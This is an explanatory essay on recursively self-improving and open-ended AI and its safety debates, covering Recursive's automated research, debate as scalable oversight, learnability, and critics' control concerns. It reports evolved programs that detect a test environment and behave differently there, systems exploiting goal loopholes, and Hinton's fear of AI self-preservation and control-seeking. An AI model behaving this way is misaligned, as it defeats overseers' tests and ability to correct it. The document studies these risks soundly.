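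The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues described it in a 2025 paper whose last author is Jeff Clune, another of the pioneers Rocktäschel credits. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, including mediocre ones that might serve as stepping stones. Its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. An agent that gets better at programming should also get better at reprogramming itself, so it improves itself more directly than Promptbreeder does. As with Promptbreeder, though, the underlying language model stayed fixed.

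Both systems support the abstract's cautious claim that AI "hints at" making its own discoveries. Like Promptbreeder, they also depend on a score that people chose. Rocktäschel wants AI to move away from narrow objectives, but self-improvement has so far worked best with them.

### Recursive's attempt to close the loop

After leaving Google DeepMind, Rocktäschel co-founded Recursive, which wants to automate scientific discovery, beginning with AI research. Socher (2026), in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a talk to software engineers, named him as a co-founder and described the long-term aim as a "Eureka machine" that would make nearly all of humanity's inventions. In July 2026 the company announced a deal with Amazon's cloud business. Socher summed up the reasoning as "AI is code, and AI can code" in Amazon's *Recursive signs 410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale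 self-improving AI*.

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) presented the first results on 11 June. The system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment, with many lines of research running at once. It set records on three tests:

- NanoChat Autoresearch asks for the best small language model that one graphics chip can train in a fixed time. The measure is how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* gives Recursive's score as 0.9109, against 0.9372 for a community of people and AI agents.
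- The NanoGPT Speedrun is a race to train a small model to a set standard. According to Clune's figures in Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), the system cut 3% from a record that people had been refining for more than two years.
- SOL-ExecBench measures the speed of GPU kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on graphics chips. Here the system reduced the remaining gap to the theoretical optimum by 18%.

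Clune attributes the system's design to principles from open-endedness research. It is hard to tell how much those principles contributed, because ordinary coding agents had recently done something similar. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), published a month earlier, two commercial agents carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks on another track of the same contest, where the goal is to use as few training steps as possible. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and the better one got down to 2,930. The tracks differ, so the percentages aren't comparable, but a capable model can evidently achieve a lot through persistence alone. Prime Intellect also ran 18 models through 153 attempts at the speedrun because, according to its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the field still lacked convincing tests of whether AI can do research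 independently.

A speedrun also has a measure of success that is fixed in advance. Flint, Recursive's coding model released in October 2026, is a more realistic test, since making a usable product involves many decisions and has no single score. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, the model has 40 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion at a time, so it can run quickly on a laptop, and the company built it from scratch in under four months.

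Recursive's Eureka Machine searched for the model's architecture, starting from a design with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active. After training, it looked for ways to compress the model. Contrary to common practice, it stored the output layer at very low precision, then found a training method that recovered the lost accuracy in almost half the usual number of steps. The compressed model scored within 0.7 points of the original. The Eureka Machine also wrote specialised code for Apple and Nvidia chips.

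Recursive says the machine "helped develop nearly every part" of the process and describes the builders of Flint as a "small team of people and agents". This is weaker than Constantin's (2026) headline, *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*. People set the company's goal and supplied at least some of the starting points, but Recursive doesn't break down how many hours or decisions came from each side. No matching team tried to build the same model without the machine, so we can't say how much time it saved.

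Flint is a better model than Promptbreeder could have produced, because automated research helped to make its weights. Full self-improvement would also require the models that the Eureka Machine helps to build to make the Eureka Machine better at research. Recursive describes its goal as a process that improves with each model, and Flint as the starting point.

### Has AI sped up AI research at Google DeepMind?

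Rocktäschel's former employer, Google DeepMind, has far more researchers and computing power than Recursive, so if AI were already accelerating AI research, the effect ought to be visible there. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

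Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The two statements may be compatible. Kavukcuoglu could have been talking about work done after the October report, or about how often the company releases models, which can increase without each model improving any faster. AI assistance may also have been substantial by October but only made up for research getting harder, which would leave the index rising at its old rate. Still, the October report was based on measurements and the interview remark was not, so for now the report deserves more weight. If Kavukcuoglu is right, the index should begin to climb faster, by more than the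 extra computing power can explain.

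## What did the talk say about safety?

Two of the three practical results Rocktäschel lists in the keynote's abstract, automated red-teaming and AI debate, are safety techniques. He presents both as signs that language models can improve themselves. He does not use the words "safety", "risk" or "alignment" (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) in the abstract.

It is not yet known whether Rocktäschel discussed safety on stage or in the questions afterwards, because no recording, transcript or attendee's notes have turned up. His abstract doesn't mention safety, but a talk can differ from its abstract. The announced abstract for Zico Kolter's ICLR keynote, for example, was about stopping people from manipulating language models, but according to one attendee's notes, AI safety was only the last of four strands of research he reviewed.

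Of the five keynote abstracts in ICLR's 2025 announcement, only Rocktäschel's and Yi Ma's leave out safety. Dawn Song of Berkeley planned to cover the risks of AI agents, their misuse in cyberattacks and how policy should respond. Song-Chun Zhu, who runs an AI institute in Beijing, planned to end with an approach to the safety of general AI. Rocktäschel used the same abstract for a talk in Stuttgart where he was the only speaker, so the other keynotes' coverage of safety may not explain why he left it out.

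Other researchers in his field also keep the subjects apart. Jeff Clune names the risks of open-ended AI on a lecture slide, where he adds that his talk is not about them. Foom, a publication that covers self-improving AI, asked the organisers of an ICLR workshop on recursive self-improvement why their website and proposal said so little about safety. One of them agreed that they "could make the 'safety' emphasis clearer".

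Rocktäschel had talked about safety before. His October 2024 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk included about four minutes on attacks against AI systems, under two on the safety of language models, and nearly six on whether people can understand what AI produces, according to its contents list.

### Debate as a safety technique

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. A juror can often decide between two expert witnesses without being able to do either expert's job. Similarly, the judge of a debate between two models only has to follow the exchange, because each model has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

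Rocktäschel probably had in mind the experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a paper he co-wrote with Akbir Khan and others. The paper is among the recent projects listed for his interview in TWIML's *Is Artificial Superintelligence Imminent?* (2024). In the experiment, two language models read a long story and debated a comprehension question about it over several rounds, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge, either a weaker language model or a person, could not read the story. Debaters could quote from it, and a tool showed the judge which quotations appeared in the text.

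| Judge | Correct without help | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 88% |

Before the debate, the model judge did no better than guessing, which would get half the answers right. Khan and colleagues also found that debate did better than "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. This was a fairer test than comparing debate with no help at all, because a judge might learn something from any well-informed adviser, even a dishonest one.

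The paper's title refers to a more surprising result, that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Khan and colleagues increased persuasiveness by, for example, generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. Nobody told the debaters which answer was correct, but the extra skill seems to have helped the side arguing for the correct answer more than the side arguing for the wrong one.

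Rocktäschel probably listed debate under self-improvement because selecting only for winning debates produced better answers, although the selection method stayed the same.

Later experiments support part of the result. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates against copies of itself, and judges became more accurate as the model improved. They found no such benefit from training consultants. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming, and it beat consultancy on all of them. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information.

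The difference matters a good deal for ASI. A judge who hasn't read a story can settle most disputes about it by looking at the right quotation, but people overseeing an ASI might have all the relevant documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. The evidence for that case is much weaker. The 2024 models were also far less capable than today's, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a person would judge a debate between current systems.

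Automated red-teaming has a more direct safety use, since it helps developers find a model's failures and correct them.

### The safety section of the 2024 paper

Hughes, Rocktäschel and their colleagues wrote far more about safety in the paper behind the keynote's main claim. They give it one of the paper's five sections and argue that researchers should pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem", because the right safeguards may depend on how a system works. They call solutions to the problems they list "minimum specifications", and say that people should not be trying to build a powerful system without them.

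Some of the problems come from what the AI makes and does. A discovery can have harmful uses as well as good ones, and the danger grows if the system acts on its discoveries. It might also learn a different goal from the one its designers intended, or exploit a loophole in the goal's wording. Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration, so they hope to borrow methods from reinforcement learning, such as penalising an agent for large side effects.

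The paper's most distinctive argument is that people can oversee an open-ended system only if they understand at least part of what its new artifacts mean. If the artifacts become too complex for that, people can no longer give informed guidance. The artifacts are then no longer learnable to humans, so under the paper's definition the system is no longer open-ended for them. Safety and usefulness would therefore both require the system's artifacts to remain understandable to the people observing it.

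Hughes and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. Researchers could study the inside of the system with automated tools, although a system that can discover almost anything would be very hard to explain. Or they could design the system to teach people as it goes. For this second approach, they cite the 2018 debate proposal as an example of a design that could help people understand and control the AI. Less than a year later, Rocktäschel's abstract presented debate as a way for language models to improve themselves. Debate can serve both purposes, but someone who read only the abstract would not learn why Irving and colleagues invented it.

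People may understand a system and still be unable to steer it. Hughes and colleagues point out that an open-ended system often has no clear objective for a designer to edit and is "increasingly unpredictable by design". People could choose which artifacts it builds on, as visitors to Picbreeder did with pictures. But a system that makes millions of artifacts would also have to select which surprising ones to show people. Hughes and colleagues say that directing such a system without ending its open-endedness is an open problem. The problem is also practical, since a program exploring all of mathematics could end up producing theorems that nobody wants.

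Hughes and colleagues also expect trouble when people, institutions and machines interact. Feedback loops could produce something like a stock market flash crash, and two systems that work well separately might bring each other to a halt. Since nobody can foresee every failure, they want safeguards that adapt to new failures and get stronger as a result, but they don't present a working example.

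In their section on safety, Hughes and colleagues openly acknowledge how little anyone had solved, and they rely on methods that other researchers had mostly developed for simpler systems. They also write that they don't want to separate safety from the rest of open-endedness research, so it is awkward that Rocktäschel's abstract describes that research without mentioning safety.

### The conflict between control and creativity

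In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI: Tensions Between Control and Creativity* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman had already asked whether anyone can control the creativity of an open-ended system productively and predictably. Rocktäschel credits Clune and Lehman as pioneers, so this criticism comes from inside the field.

People run an open-ended search to get results they would not have thought of, so they can't write a complete list of results to forbid. They will lose most of the discoveries if they allow only what they already know to be safe, but allowing anything unfamiliar will also let in harmful results that no rule anticipated.

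*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) collects examples of this. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied themselves too quickly. The population evolved to detect the test environment and not reproduce there, while reproducing quickly everywhere else. These were tiny programs with no understanding of what a test was, but selection favoured whatever passed it. A more capable system under similar pressure could presumably find subtler ways to pass.

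Critics also presented a paper at an ICLR 2025 workshop on self-improving models. In *Safety Is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth and colleagues (2025) argued that open-ended AI is hard to predict, control and keep aligned because it changes and propagates itself. They still accept that open-ended discovery is key to problems that nobody can solve by following a fixed objective.

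A comparison with an ordinary product makes their case clearer. A company can test a chatbot for a month and release that same version, so the test results still apply. An open-ended system may have gained new abilities by the time the testers write their report. It may also have drifted from its designers' intentions through many small changes that each looked harmless. If it builds on its own earlier artifacts, an undetected mistake can become part of everything that follows.

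Sheth and colleagues therefore propose oversight, constraints and safety tests that adapt as the system does, and they want companies, academics, governments and funders to share the work. In 2026 they argued that safety must come before deployment. That order is sensible, but passing a test before release would not be enough for a system that keeps learning. Somebody would also have to be able to stop it or reverse its changes later.

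One difficulty with adaptive oversight is that the overseers must keep pace. If people are too slow, AI systems will have to do some of the checking, and people will need a reason to trust them. Debate is one attempt to provide that reason.

### Does learnability answer the critics?

Learnability is the closest thing in the 2024 paper to a reply. If every artifact has to be learnable to people, a system can't produce discoveries that no human could follow. This would rule out some of the worst cases and give designers something they could try to measure.

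The formal condition is too weak to do much more. It requires an observer's predictions of a later artifact to improve as the observer sees more artifacts, but it doesn't require the predictions to be good. Suppose an overseer's expected error about some future artifact falls from 100 to 99 after a year of study. The system meets the condition, although the overseer still has almost no idea what the artifact will be. The novelty condition adds to the problem by making unpredictability, which Sheth and colleagues count as a danger, part of the definition.

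The choice of loss creates another gap. A chemist who scores only predictions of how well compounds treat a disease could find a system perfectly learnable without learning anything about the compounds' toxicity. Hughes and colleagues could reasonably answer that the observer should care about harm, but people would then have to know in advance which harms to look for, and the control problem arose because they didn't know.

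Some dangerous things are also easy to learn. Clear instructions for a new weapon would be novel and learnable, and the clearer they were, the more people could misuse them.

Learning about the artifacts also doesn't necessarily reveal the system's goal. Ofria could have learned to predict exactly how his organisms behaved in the test environment and still have been wrong about how they behaved outside it. An observer has to see how the system behaves in the situations that matter, or have a way to inspect its internals.

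Hughes and colleagues don't claim that learnability solves all this. They treat steering as a separate problem, which begins only once people understand the system well enough to give useful feedback. Learnability is better seen as a condition for human oversight than as a safety guarantee, since a designer could build a learnable system without answering most of the critics' objections.

### What Rocktäschel and his colleagues have said since

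Rocktäschel appeared with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at a 2025 event run by the investment firm Hg. According to Hg's summary, *How will AI change the world?*, both researchers "sounded warnings", but all the specific warnings it includes are Hinton's. He feared that AI systems would develop an instinct for self-preservation, seek control because it helps with almost any goal, and compete with one another in an evolutionary struggle. The remarks credited to Rocktäschel are about progress, including his view that AI had already reached the general intelligence of a "not very bright adult". Hg wrote the summary for business leaders, so it may have left out Rocktäschel's warnings.

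Edward Hughes gave a more developed argument in his 2025 talk. Air Street Press reports that he compared self-improving AI with children. Each generation can become more capable than its parents, and people do not fear this because education, institutions and norms shape how children use their abilities. Open-ended AI that develops within human culture might therefore be safer than a tool built in isolation.

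The comparison is helpful in that societies do manage people whose actions they can't predict. But children take nearly twenty years to grow up, share their parents' biology, and can't copy themselves. Laws and norms also work partly because no single person is much more powerful than everyone else together. An ASI might have none of these limits. Air Street Press adds that the approach would need visibility, control and aligned incentives, none of which is guaranteed today.

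Recursive, the company Rocktäschel co-founded, promises on its home page to "prioritize safety" throughout and to make sure that its system helps humanity flourish. In its announcement with Amazon, the company describes its AI as running experiments on how to improve itself safely. Neither statement includes a test that the system must pass or a result that would make the company stop.

Another co-founder, Clune, gives the longest explanation in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He writes that he has lost sleep over the question for more than a decade, and that open-ended algorithms carry unique risks because they are creative and can surprise their makers. He continues because he expects ASI to cure diseases and end much poverty, and thinks these benefits outweigh the dangers. He also believes that somebody will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so careful people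 should be among the builders. He argues that open-ended algorithms can also search for a model's hidden abilities and weaknesses, which helps developers fix them.

Working systems support the last argument, though finding a weakness is easier than proving that none remain. How he weighs benefits against risks is harder to assess because he puts no numbers on either. Whether self-improving AI is inevitable also depends partly on what people like Clune decide, since each laboratory that joins the race gives the others another reason to think they can't prevent it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses this as a game in which each party chooses whether to start the process while another faces the same choice. He argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. If he is right, Clune's confidence that the benefits will prevail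 is more a personal judgment than a finding.

One of Rocktäschel's ideas for Recursive bears on learnability. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, he draws on the writer Stanisław Lem's concept of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with or integrate. Recursive hopes to break through that barrier. If its AI does so by helping people understand more, it will meet the condition that Rocktäschel and his co-authors set in 2024. If the AI does the understanding for them, science could continue past the barrier, but human overseers would not keep up.
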